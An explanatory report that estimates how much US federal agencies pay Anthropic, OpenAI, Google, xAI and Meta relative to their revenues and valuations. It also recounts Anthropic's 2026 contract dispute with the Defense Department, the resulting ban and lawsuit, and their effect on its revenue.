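When Anthropic announced the October deal, it estimated that the discounts would save the government $1 billion. The Vanguard USA (2026) noted that nobody has independently verified this figure. Unlike GSA's totals, the estimate is based on a known discount, so it can be used to roughly calculate payments.

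At a 40% discount, saving $1 billion takes $2.5 billion of use at list price ($1 billion ÷ 0.40), for which buyers pay $1.5 billion. The discount runs for about 27 months, from late October 2026 to January 2029, so the payments average about $0.67 billion a year.

The $0.67 billion is a forecast, not an obligation or a contract ceiling. It assumes Anthropic meant that the $1 billion saving covers the whole term. If the saving were for a single year, payments would be $1.5 billion a year. The forecast also assumes that Anthropic compared the discounted price with the list price for the same amount of use. If Anthropic also counted something else, such as staff time saved, payments would be smaller.

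Federal agencies account for only part of the total, because state, local, tribal and territorial governments can use the discount too. Anthropic didn't say how much of the saving would go to each. If federal agencies did half the buying, they would pay about $0.33 billion a year, and if they did a quarter, about $0.17 billion. The Defense Department is unlikely to add much while its dispute with Anthropic continues. Resellers and cloud companies may also keep some of the money.

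$0.67 billion a year is only about $29 for each of the 23 million public employees whom OpenAI counts as eligible for its similar offer. But Anthropic says that about 500 federal, state and local organizations use Claude, and they would have to spend an average of $1.3 million each per year to reach that total. HHS, which has far more staff than most of them, apparently planned to spend less than $350,000 on six months of Claude, or less than $700,000 a year.

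Anthropic can therefore meet its forecast only with many more customers or much heavier use. The company says use across federal civilian agencies grew about 20-fold in the past year, which makes a large increase plausible. But for most of that year agencies paid a flat $1 for Claude regardless of use, so the growth is weak evidence of how much they will buy when they pay 60% of the list price for every token.

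OpenAI published no savings estimate for its deal, so the same calculation isn't possible for ChatGPT. OpenAI's discount is larger than Anthropic's, and it reports that more than one million government employees have access, so civilian agencies could be paying it more or less than they pay Anthropic.

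## How do federal payments compare with developers' revenues and valuations?

Anthropic earns less than 1% of its revenue from contracts with government agencies. OpenAI, Meta and Alphabet (Google's parent company) publish no such figure, but recorded federal payments to each are a tiny fraction of its sales. SpaceX, which owns xAI, earns about a fifth of its revenue from US agencies, apparently almost all of it for rockets and satellites.

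In the table, "obligated" covers the Defense Department's commitments since June 2025, not a year's income.

| Developer | Latest revenue | Valuation | Known federal money | Federal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $16.96 billion booked, third quarter of 2026 | $1.63 trillion, December 3, 2026 | $2.0 million obligated | Under 1%, perhaps including other governments |
| OpenAI | About $13 billion for 2025, press-reported | $1.25 trillion, a target, December 2026 | $5.5 million obligated | Unknown |
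| Google (Alphabet) | About $400 billion booked, 2025 | No separate value for its AI models | $2.0 million obligated, plus cloud orders of up to $10.5 million | Unknown, under 10% |
| xAI (SpaceX) | $18.7 billion booked, 2025, including $3.2 billion from AI | $1.77 trillion at the June 2026 offer price | About $3.7 billion of SpaceX's 2025 revenue; $2.0 million obligated to xAI | About 20% for SpaceX, unknown for xAI |
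| Meta | About $200 billion booked, 2025 | No separate value for its AI models | None known | Unknown, under 10% |

Accounting rules explain some of the gaps in the data. A company listed in the US must disclose any customer that provides 10% or more of its revenue, and the whole federal government counts as one customer. Alphabet and Meta report no customer of that size, so the federal share of each company's revenue could be anything below 10%. OpenAI is still private and doesn't publish accounts.

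### What Anthropic's "less than 1%" covers

Government agency contracts brought in less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to a Reuters report in Mint. Reuters saw a draft of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) before the company filed it on October 26 in preparation for selling shares to the public. Reuters paraphrased the draft without specifying which governments, sales or year the figure covers.

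If Anthropic's disclosed figure includes foreign agencies or state customers such as California's departments, the federal share is lower. If Anthropic recorded sales through Palantir, cloud companies or Carahsoft as commercial revenue, the federal share could be higher.

Indirect sales would probably have to be very large to raise the federal share of a developer's revenue above 1%, though. Anthropic's revenue was about $35 billion for the twelve months to September 2026, so its federal sales would have to exceed $350 million. Unless direct sales already made up a substantial part of that, indirect sales would have to exceed the roughly $312 million a year that the whole military might spend on chatbots from every supplier. The comparison isn't conclusive, because heavy use inside a system such as Maven could cost more than a chatbot subscription.

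The choice of year matters more, because Anthropic has grown so fast. The table applies the 1% limit to four measures of its revenue. It also shows $100 million as a share of each, since the Defense Department would have paid that much a year if it had spent the full $200 million ceiling evenly over two years.

| Anthropic's revenue | Amount | 1% of that amount | $100 million as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
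| 2025, booked | $4.6 billion | $46 million | 2.2% |
| First quarter of 2026, annualized | $18.9 billion | $189 million | 0.5% |
| Twelve months to September 2026, booked | $35 billion | $350 million | 0.3% |
| Third quarter of 2026, annualized | $67.8 billion | $678 million | 0.15% |

"Annual revenue" most naturally means revenue for 2025, the last full year. On that reading, government agencies together paid Anthropic less than $46 million. The Defense Department's award record shows $2.0 million, so up to $44 million could have come from other governments, other agencies and any classified work.

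If Anthropic meant the twelve months to September 2026, the limit rises to $350 million, but the figure becomes harder to interpret because President Trump's order that agencies stop using Claude covered the last seven of those months. A low share would partly reflect that order and understate what agencies might otherwise have spent.

Anthropic estimates in its IPO prospectus that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. These customers probably include other AI companies that train their own models on Claude's answers. The share amounts to roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of the $33.24 billion in revenue for the first nine months of the year. Anthropic could therefore lose more revenue by strictly enforcing its terms than by losing every government customer.

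### The $200 million award in days of revenue

Anthropic's 2025 revenue was $4.6 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi. Its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $16.956 billion, according to the amended prospectus cited in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), slightly more than the $16.8 billion in earlier reports. Anthropic therefore took in about $184 million a day over the 92-day quarter.

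At that rate, the $200 million ceiling equals about 1.1 days of sales. The $2.0 million that the department obligated equals about 16 minutes.

The award was much larger relative to Anthropic's revenue when the company accepted it. In the third quarter of 2025, just after the announcement, revenue was $1.382 billion, or about $15 million a day, so the award's ceiling equaled about 13 days of revenue.

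Annual payments make a fairer comparison, since the department would have spread the money over the life of the agreement. At $100 million a year, the award would have been about 2.2% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue. It is about 0.15% of annualized revenue for the third quarter of 2026, which is nearly 15 times the 2025 figure. To keep its payments at 2.2% of revenue, the department would have to pay Anthropic about $1.5 billion a year, more than seven times the agreement's ceiling.

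Anthropic rejected the any-lawful-use term in the first quarter of 2026, so that quarter's revenue is the most useful figure for judging its refusal. Rijo gives revenue of $16.286 billion for the first half of the year and $11.555 billion for the second quarter, which leaves $4.7 billion for the first quarter, or $18.9 billion annualized. The refusal therefore put at risk $100 million a year, about 0.5% of the company's direct revenue, and only if the department would have spent the whole ceiling.

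Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that about 250 Anthropic customers each brought in at least $10 million over the twelve months to September, and more than 1,900 brought in at least $1 million. A department paying $100 million a year would have been a big customer by that standard, but far smaller than the five largest, which paid an average of about $1.7 billion each in nine months. A department that paid only the recorded $2.0 million would have been one of the 1,900.

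Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* reports that Anthropic made over $1 billion in interest in the first half of 2026. At that pace, about five weeks of interest would equal the entire $200 million it would have earned from the award.

### Anthropic's valuation since its listing

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. It sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, up from the 825 million shares at $70 to $78 proposed two days before trading began in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Together with a $26 billion private sale to business partners, the listing raised about $119.5 billion before expenses, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). That is almost 600 times the Defense Department's ceiling.

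Press reports value the company in two ways, and mixing them up produces large errors. The Tech Portal, a technology news site, values it at about $1.1 trillion based on shares outstanding and about $1.5 trillion "fully diluted", both at $83 a share. The fully diluted figure includes shares that the company may have to issue later, for example to employees who hold stock options. The $2 trillion that newspapers reported on the first day was also fully diluted.

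CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* put the company's market value at about $1.63 trillion on December 3, based on shares outstanding. That was almost $400 billion below the value in first-day headlines two weeks earlier, even though the share price had risen from an opening $111.50 to a record $122.18. The fully diluted value at the record price would be about $2.2 trillion.

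Defense revenue of $100 million a year equals 0.006% of Anthropic's $1.63 trillion valuation, but a fairer comparison uses the multiple of revenue at which investors value the company. That multiple is about 24 times annualized third-quarter revenue. If it also applied to defense revenue, $100 million a year would support about $2.4 billion of the company's value, or 0.15%. This matches defense's share of revenue because the method values every dollar of sales equally. Investors would probably pay less for defense work that needs a lot of staff time.

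Anthropic's shares move far more than that for no clear reason. They fell to $73.85 on November 25 and were 65% higher by December 3. On December 3, the company's market value rose by about $140 billion, or 58 times the value of a $100 million contract at the multiple above. If the government canceled such a contract, the direct loss would be too small to detect in the share price.

Outside shareholders also have little power to force a change of policy if the share price falls. Anthropic's seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters through a special share. They own about 10% of the company between them, so they would lose money if the price fell, but they wouldn't have to answer to other investors for it.

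### OpenAI, Google and Meta

OpenAI's figures are the least certain because they come from press reports, not published accounts. Those reports put its 2025 revenue at about $13 billion, or $36 million a day. At that rate, the $200 million ceiling on its Defense Department award equaled five to six days of revenue, and $100 million a year would have been about 0.8% of annual revenue.

Press reports in 2026 put OpenAI's run rate several times higher than its 2025 revenue. If the run rate is five times as high, or $65 billion, the ceiling equals about 1.1 days of sales and $100 million a year is 0.15% of revenue, almost the same share as for Anthropic. If it is three times as high, the share is 0.26%, so the uncertainty about OpenAI's revenue makes little difference to the result.

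The Defense Department's recorded commitments to OpenAI are much smaller than the ceiling. The prototype agreement and the Cyber Command training contract total $5.5 million, or 0.04% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue.

Civilian agencies could add far more under OpenAI's new token prices. Federal payments would reach 1% of a $65 billion run rate if agencies paid $650 million a year. OpenAI says that more than one million government employees have access to its products. If exactly one million used them, each would have to use about $54 of tokens a month after the 50% discount. Software engineers who run AI agents all day could easily use that much, but an office worker who asks a chatbot a few questions probably wouldn't.

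OpenAI's valuation is also less certain than Anthropic's. EconoTimes describes $1.25 trillion as OpenAI's latest reduced target for a private valuation, meaning the price the company hopes investors will pay. Anthropic's $1.63 trillion is based on trades of its shares.

The Defense Department's award is very small relative to Alphabet's revenue, which was about $400 billion in 2025. The award's $200 million ceiling equals less than five hours of that revenue. At $100 million a year, the award comes to about 0.025% of annual revenue.

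Most of Alphabet's revenue comes from advertising, so a better comparison is Google Cloud, the division that sells its Gemini models to businesses and agencies. Google Cloud took in more than $50 billion in 2025, so $100 million a year would be less than 0.2% of its sales, close to the current figure for Anthropic. The government's leverage could be greater than that share suggests, because agencies also rent computing and storage from Google Cloud, and an official could threaten those orders to put pressure on Google over Gemini. There is no public figure for the total value of those orders.

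Meta sells almost no AI models to the government. It wasn't one of the four companies with a Defense Department award, and nearly all its revenue comes from advertising. It has also released many of its models for anyone to download, so an agency can run them on its own machines without paying Meta. A $100 million award would be 0.05% of Meta's 2025 revenue.

### SpaceX, whose federal business is mostly rockets and satellites

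SpaceX is the one company in the table for which the federal government is a major customer. Its 2025 revenue was about $18.7 billion, with one-fifth, or about $3.7 billion, from US government agencies, according to its May 2026 prospectus as reported in Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026). The total includes xAI and the social network X, which SpaceX absorbed in February 2026. If hardly any of their $3.2 billion in revenue was federal, government agencies accounted for about 24% of the rest.

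The government pays SpaceX for things that have little to do with AI. In 2025 SpaceX flew 11 of the 12 medium and heavy launches in the main national security launch program, and all five US cargo and crew missions to the International Space Station. It also sells Starshield, a military version of its Starlink satellite network that can track targets and warn of missile launches.

The investor Tomasz Tunguz breaks down SpaceX's 2025 revenue into $11.4 billion from Starlink, $4.1 billion from the space business and $3.2 billion from AI. The AI segment combines advertising on X, subscriptions and xAI's computing infrastructure, so its revenue includes more than sales of Grok, xAI's model. The government's share of the segment's revenue is unknown. The Defense Department has obligated $2.0 million to xAI, equal to 0.06% of the segment's revenue, and civilian agencies pay $0.42 each for Grok.

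If the department spent $100 million a year on Grok, that would be about 3% of the AI segment's revenue and a larger share of xAI's sales excluding X's advertising. The same award would have been a smaller share of Anthropic's revenue, even in 2025. Among the four companies with defense awards, the money would probably matter most to xAI.

SpaceX's exposure to federal spending could affect Grok's funding. The AI segment lost $6.4 billion in 2025 and another $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*. It also spent $12.7 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025. SpaceX has to cover those costs from its other businesses, borrowing or investors. Semafor reports that Starlink's adjusted profit of $7.1 billion exceeded the whole company's $6.6 billion. If the government cut its satellite orders, SpaceX would have less money to train the next Grok.

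The effect would be smaller than the $3.7 billion suggests, since the government's payments aren't all profit. The space business had an operating loss equal to 16% of its revenue in 2025. Via Satellite's *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Gives First Look Into Company’s Financials* (2026) reports that the company as a whole had an operating loss of $2.6 billion.

The government could also influence Grok through Elon Musk, who controls 85% of the votes at SpaceX. An official who threatened a satellite order over Grok's behavior would be pressuring the person with the final say on how SpaceX trains and releases the model. Officials couldn't apply pressure this way if the model business and the government business had different owners.

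Such a threat would be hard to carry out because the government would have trouble replacing the company that flies almost all its large national security launches and every US mission to the space station. It could more plausibly threaten to withhold future business, such as the next round of Starshield orders, which SpaceX wants in order to grow, but SpaceX could respond with a threat of its own.

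SpaceX is also about to become much less dependent on the government. Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent computing power from SpaceX's AI arm for about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is in place, which Anthropic expected in December, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. That is about $37 billion a year, twice SpaceX's 2025 revenue. If nothing else changed, the federal share of SpaceX's revenue would drop from 20% to about 7%.

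Each month, Anthropic would pay SpaceX nearly as much as the US government paid SpaceX in all of 2025. Anthropic can cancel with 90 days' notice from 2027, so the payments may not last until 2029. But while the deal lasts, Anthropic, a rival AI developer, would have far more leverage over SpaceX as a buyer than the US government does.

### How the result changes under more generous assumptions

The recorded obligations almost certainly understate what the government pays, so the comparison needs testing with larger sums. The table does this for Anthropic.

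| Assumed payments in one year | Amount | Share of the past twelve months ($35 billion) | Share of the annualized third quarter ($67.8 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times the obligations on record | $20 million | 0.06% | 0.03% |
| The full award ceiling | $200 million | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Anthropic's forecast of discounted sales to all US governments | $670 million | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| All four developers' ceilings | $800 million | 2.3% | 1.2% |
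| The forecast plus the full award ceiling | $870 million | 2.5% | 1.3% |

Even ten times the Defense Department's recorded spending on Claude would be too small to affect any decision about the business. If the department spent the contract's full ceiling in one year, it would still account for less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue.

The only sums in the table that reach 1% of annualized third-quarter revenue require much more spending than anyone has recorded. One is Anthropic's own forecast, which includes state and local buyers and assumes a large increase in use. The forecast runs to January 2029, so it should be compared with revenue over those years, and its share will be below 1% if Anthropic's sales keep growing. Another is the combined ceiling for all four developers, which would go to Anthropic only if the department dropped Anthropic's rivals and spent the full amount at once.

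If the government had paid the full $200 million ceiling in one year, that would have been about 1.5% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue. For SpaceX's AI segment it would have been about 6%, the highest figure for any of the four companies on a plausible reading of the contracts.

The payments look larger next to Anthropic's profit than next to its revenue. The company made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026. An award of $100 million a year would bring in $25 million a quarter, or 0.2% of the company's revenue for that quarter. If serving the department cost nothing, the same $25 million would have been 2.6% of the quarter's operating profit.

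Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, about 3% of revenue, and losing $25 million in sales would have made that loss about 4% worse. Its net loss is even less useful for comparison. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) explains that $94.3 billion of the $104 billion net loss for the first nine months was a non-cash accounting charge, which arose because the company's rising valuation increased the value of notes that convert into shares. Cash flow from operations is a steadier guide. It was about $3.9 billion in the first half of the year, and six months of the award would have been 1.3% of that.

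All these percentages are too high, because Anthropic would save much of the cost of staffing the award if the work stopped.

If a federal customer left, Anthropic could also rent less short-term computing, which costs far more than capacity booked years ahead. It spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter. Civilian agencies buy Claude at a discount, so losing some of their business in a quarter when the company is short of computing capacity might not reduce its profit at all.

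## What did Anthropic lose when the government stopped buying from it?

Anthropic lost most of its work for the Defense Department and, for several weeks at least, much of its business with civilian agencies. Nobody has published the total cost. In March 2026 its executives told a federal court that the government's actions could cut its revenue for the year by billions of dollars. By the end of September Anthropic had taken in $33.24 billion, nearly twice the roughly $18 billion it had expected for all of 2026.

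### How a contract negotiation became a ban

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Defense Department cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work after an 18-month review. From March 2025, the department had Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. Anthropic's usage policy for the department allowed some uses that its commercial policy did not, such as offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

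Those two exclusions existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see the department's prompts or switch the model off, so it relied on the department to comply.

In the fall of 2025 the two sides began discussing Claude's place on GenAI.mil, and the department demanded a term allowing any lawful use. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two exclusions. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) explains why. On surveillance, Amodei argued that the law had fallen behind the technology. Agencies can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defense, but that today's models weren't reliable enough to control them. Anthropic offered to work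 with the department on reliability, but the department didn't accept.

Starting in December, Amodei exchanged draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Hegseth's January order extended the same demand to every AI supplier, which probably made it harder to grant one company an exception.

On February 24 Amodei met Hegseth, who called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said the department had other suppliers that had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the department, its partners or any other agency. He also raised the possibility of getting Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense requires. Amodei pointed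 out that Hegseth was threatening to label Anthropic a security risk while also treating Claude as essential to security.

*The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic turned down what the Pentagon called its "best and final" offer. Amodei published the refusal on February 26.

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and wrote that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with Anthropic. OpenAI made its own deal with the department within hours. It later admitted that the announcement looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said it was renegotiating some terms (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic sues the Pentagon after being labeled a threat to national security*).

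Civilian agencies quickly stopped or suspended their work with Anthropic. GSA took the company's models off USAi, its AI platform for agencies, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude the same day. The Treasury removed it within a week. The National Nuclear Security Administration sent Anthropic stop-work orders, and the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access until it received further guidance.

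The formal designation, dated March 3, was narrower than Hegseth's post. It excluded Anthropic from national security systems but didn't bar contractors from all business with the company. On March 5 the department's chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from every system and told them to write the ban into contracts with defense companies.

Anthropic sued on March 9. On March 26 a federal judge suspended the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and the designation. Civilian agencies could then return to Claude, but the Defense Department didn't have to keep buying it. An appeals court upheld the department's designation in September, and Anthropic asked for a rehearing.

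### Why the department said it acted

Michael set out the department's case in a four-page memo dated March 2. He wrote that Anthropic had grown from a manageable negotiating problem into an unacceptable threat. He said the company had insisted on terms stricter than the law, claimed an approval role in military decisions, used the talks for publicity, and become hostile in the press. He also said its leadership had questioned the use of Claude during an active operation. He argued that the department would therefore depend on a "black box" controlled by a hostile company, which might disable the model or change its behavior in the middle of a fight.

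Michael explained two of these complaints in later declarations. He said the complaint about an approval role came from a meeting on December 4, 2025, where Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the exclusions. The complaint about an operation concerned an Anthropic executive's remark to a software vendor. Before the ban, Amodei had told the department that the company had no objection to that use.

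In court, the government cited its distrust of Anthropic and a fear that the company might build undisclosed guardrails into its models, according to Lawfare. Anthropic presented unrebutted evidence that it can't access or alter a model once the department has installed it. The judge concluded in August that the government was punishing the company for its public criticism.

Hegseth's ultimatum was a plain attempt to get Anthropic to change its terms. Michael also kept negotiating after the designation, and on the morning of March 4 he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close". The department's motive affects what the episode shows about purchasing leverage, because if it had only wanted a supplier that wouldn't limit it, it would have succeeded by switching, and Anthropic's refusal wouldn't count as a failure to change the company's conduct.

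### What Anthropic's executives told the court

Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, estimated the loss under two readings of the government's actions in a declaration that appears at length in The Times of India's *Anthropic takes US government to court*. On the narrow reading, customers would stop using Claude only in their work for the Defense Department, which would put hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue at risk. On the broad reading, customers would fear losing federal contracts if they did any business with Anthropic.

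Rao thought defense contractors and other firms that depend on the department were the most likely to take the broad reading. He estimated that Anthropic could lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from them. He then weighted all its customers by how likely each was to take the broad reading, and put the possible loss in 2026 at "multiple billions of dollars".

As of March, Anthropic had earned a little more than $5 billion since it began selling its models. A loss of $2 billion would have been 11% of the $18 billion it expected for the year.

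Other executives gave figures for particular parts of the business. Miller (2026), in *Anthropic sues to block Pentagon blacklist, warns of multibillion-dollar revenue collapse*, summarizes their filings:

- Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs sales to the public sector, said annual recurring revenue from governments had grown fourfold between December 2025 and January 2026. (Annual recurring revenue is a run rate for continuing contracts.) He had expected public-sector revenue to approach $500 million in 2026.
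- Ramasamy also said the designation could immediately erase more than $150 million in expected annual recurring revenue tied to the Defense Department.
- Paul Smith, the chief commercial officer, said a partner had switched to a rival's model for a Food and Drug Administration project, which cost Anthropic about $100 million in expected business.
- Smith said talks with financial institutions worth about $180 million had stalled, and one financial technology customer had halved its contract.

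Reports on the filings disagree about how much the stalled deals were worth. WIRED gave smaller sums, $15 million for one deal and a combined $80 million for others.

Ramasamy's $150 million figure is 75 times the $2.0 million that the department had obligated, according to the public award record. It is also more than the $100 million a year that the department would have spent on average if it had reached the award's ceiling. He was probably counting sales through other companies, such as Palantir, or orders that Anthropic expected but didn't yet have. Defense sales would still have been less than 1% of the company's expected 2026 revenue, and public-sector sales as a whole less than 3%.

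The executives had a reason to describe the worst plausible case, because Anthropic was asking for an emergency injunction and a company usually has to show serious harm to get one. On March 5, four days before the lawsuit, Amodei took a calmer tone in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), telling customers that the designation didn't affect the vast majority of them. His statement is compatible with the executives' claims, because Rao's largest figure depended on customers reading the government's actions more broadly than Anthropic thought the law allowed.

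The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed that defense contractors had begun reviewing their reliance on Claude and that many wanted to end it. More than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic with concerns. Dan Ives, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, told Fortune (2026) that companies would put "pencils down" on projects with Anthropic.

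### What happened to Anthropic's revenue

Anthropic's revenue grew faster in the first full quarter after the ban than in the quarter before. The table uses booked revenue. Its figure for the fourth quarter of 2025 is the full-year total of $4.59 billion in Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* minus revenue for the first three quarters.

| Quarter | Booked revenue | Growth from previous quarter | State of the ban |
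|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | About $2.0 billion | 48% | None |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | 131% | In force from February 27 to March 26 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | 144% | Suspended by court; Defense Department moving away from Claude |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | 47% | Appeals court upheld the designation on September 25 |

Company-stated run rates show the same growth. Anthropic's run rate was $14 billion in February, according to GIC, a Singaporean fund that led a $30 billion investment in the company that month. It had reached $47 billion by the time Anthropic confidentially filed for its share sale, Particle News reported.

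The direct losses that the executives feared were tiny compared with this growth. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose by about $27 billion between the first and second quarters, or roughly $300 million a day. At that pace, half a day of growth would replace the $150 million in defense sales, and less than two days would replace the $500 million public-sector forecast.

Growth slowed to 47% in the third quarter, which is still very fast for one quarter. The ban is a poor explanation for the slowdown, which came months after the worst of the uncertainty, but a delayed effect is possible because large customers can take months to switch suppliers. Other possible causes are computing shortages and the export restrictions in June that led Anthropic to switch off two of its newest models for a time.

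Anthropic's other customers also did not stop their projects in large numbers. In February more than 500 customers were spending at an annual rate of over $1 million. By the end of September more than 1,900 had brought in at least $1 million over the previous twelve months, which is a harder threshold to meet for a customer whose spending is rising. Financial Express also reports a net revenue retention rate of about 900%, which means existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier, after counting those who cut back or left.

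Rao had also warned that frightened investors could start a downward spiral, in which Anthropic would struggle to pay for computing power, fall behind its rivals and lose more customers. The company had needed more than $60 billion in outside capital by March. Within months of the ban, it raised another $65 billion in a single round that valued it at about $965 billion. This is good evidence that the spiral didn't begin.

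### The losses that can be traced

The best evidence of a direct loss is the Defense Department's statement in mid-June that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models (Fortune, 2026). The share of revenue lost may be different, and the department may have moved the easiest workflows first. If revenue fell in proportion, the loss would be about $100 million a year (two-thirds of Ramasamy's $150 million), or 0.2% of annualized second-quarter revenue.

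The clearest example of a loss outside defense is the Food and Drug Administration project. Anthropic's contract with its partner on that project was worth millions of dollars a year. The $100 million estimate covers expected business, not completed sales. Nothing public shows whether the financial institutions with stalled deals eventually signed.

The named losses of $150 million, $100 million and $180 million total $430 million. Anthropic's 2026 revenue will be about $50 billion if the fourth quarter only matches the third, so even losing the full $430 million would mean losing only about 0.9% of the year's revenue. That sum is 2.4% of the revenue Anthropic expected when the ban began.

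Anthropic's public-sector revenue may have fallen short of Ramasamy's forecast of nearly $500 million for calendar 2026. If the prospectus figure of less than 1% of revenue covers the twelve months to September, government contracts brought in less than $350 million. The gap is weak evidence of a loss, because the periods differ and the prospectus figure may be incomplete.

Use by civilian agencies appears to have recovered. Anthropic says weekly active users of Claude for Government have increased about eightfold since February, according to Business Today, which notes that nobody has independently verified the company's numbers. That growth brought in little money at first because the $1 offer was still running.

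The government also kept looking for ways to use Anthropic's newest technology. In April Anthropic gave government partners access to Mythos, a model it was deploying for defensive cybersecurity. News reports that month indicated that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun using it. Anthropic helped its national security customers secure critical software at no charge, so this work didn't replace the lost sales.

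Anthropic's prospectus gives no amount for the damage. The company warned that it "may experience material revenue losses" because of the president's order and the designation, according to Mint. It also told investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases, go elsewhere or ask for extra protection in their contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Prospectuses list many risks that never cause much harm, but a company that had already lost a large part of its revenue would be expected to tell investors. The lack of such a disclosure suggests that any loss up to October was small relative to the whole business.

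### Why growth doesn't prove the ban was harmless

Rao's forecast could still have been right. He estimated how much revenue Anthropic would lose because of the ban, and what it would have earned without the ban can't be observed. A loss of $3 billion would be about 6% of $50 billion in annual revenue. Anthropic's revenue rose by $6.8 billion in the second quarter alone, so total revenue could easily have grown despite a loss of that size.

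OpenAI accepted a deal with the department, but comparing its growth with Anthropic's wouldn't isolate the effect of the ban, because OpenAI's sales also depend on its own products and prices.

The full ban lasted only 27 days before the injunction. Rao's estimates assumed that the government's actions would stand, but the judge found that her injunction had limited their immediate effects. A defense contractor considering dropping Claude in March had a reason to wait by April. The revenue figures therefore reflect a short ban followed by a long legal dispute, and they can't show what Anthropic would have lost if every agency and contractor had stayed away until December.

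The timing also favored Anthropic, because it was short of computing power and could sell other customers the capacity that departing ones freed. In a year of weak demand, that capacity could sit idle, and the same ban could hurt Anthropic far more.

Anthropic's refusal probably brought in some customers. In the days after the government announced the designation, consumers supporting the company's stand drove "unprecedented demand" for Claude, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). This demand could have offset part of the direct loss, though no one has put a dollar value on it. The dispute is therefore an unusual test of the government's leverage, because a developer that lost federal business over a late delivery or a pricing disagreement couldn't expect the public to buy more in sympathy.

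### What the refusal shows about Anthropic

Before the break, the department got most of what it asked for when Anthropic agreed to remove most of its remaining restrictions. Access to GenAI.mil's 3 million potential users was at stake in the talks. These concessions may be the best evidence of purchasing leverage in the episode, but they aren't conclusive. Anthropic also said it wanted the military to use its models, and it might have made some of the changes for that reason alone.

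After the ban, Anthropic changed its tone but kept both exclusions. Amodei apologized for an internal memo, written within hours of the break, that accused OpenAI's leadership of lying. Anthropic offered to keep supplying the department during the handover and later agreed to the October discount for civilian agencies. Its dispute with the department over the exclusions was still unresolved in late October.

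When Anthropic refused, it risked more than its existing award, because Hegseth had already threatened to cut it off from the department's partners and from other agencies. If the company's private estimates on February 26 resembled Rao's figures in March, it turned down the term knowing that the threat might cost it billions. But Anthropic also thought the designation was unlawful, so it may have expected a court to block it. A threat to take away $2 billion gives the buyer much less leverage if the supplier thinks it has a good chance of failing.

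Amodei wrote that Anthropic had already forgone several hundred million dollars of revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. That is more than the $200 million ceiling of its defense award. The award alone was therefore unlikely to sway a company willing to give up that much for a policy.

Accepting the term could also have hurt Anthropic. The company told the court that dropping the exclusions would erode the purpose its founders created it for. It might have lost employees or customers who cared about that purpose. No one has published an estimate of this potential harm. If it was large, refusing may have been the better commercial choice even before the surge in consumer demand.

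Trump's order then removed much of Anthropic's reason to give in, because a threat gives a supplier reason to comply only if complying would end the punishment. Trump wrote that the government would not do business with Anthropic again, and Hegseth called his own decision final. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California read a later government filing as a concession that Anthropic couldn't have avoided the punishment simply by accepting the department's terms on February 27. If so, the clearest test of the threat lasted three days, from the ultimatum to the president's post. Michael's emails suggest that a deal was still possible for about a week afterward, but Anthropic had little assurance that the president would honor it.

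The department wanted Anthropic to delete two contract clauses that the company had no technical means of enforcing. Deleting them wouldn't have required retraining, extra testing or delaying a new model. Anthropic objected to what the government might do with Claude, so a larger contract wouldn't necessarily have changed its answer.

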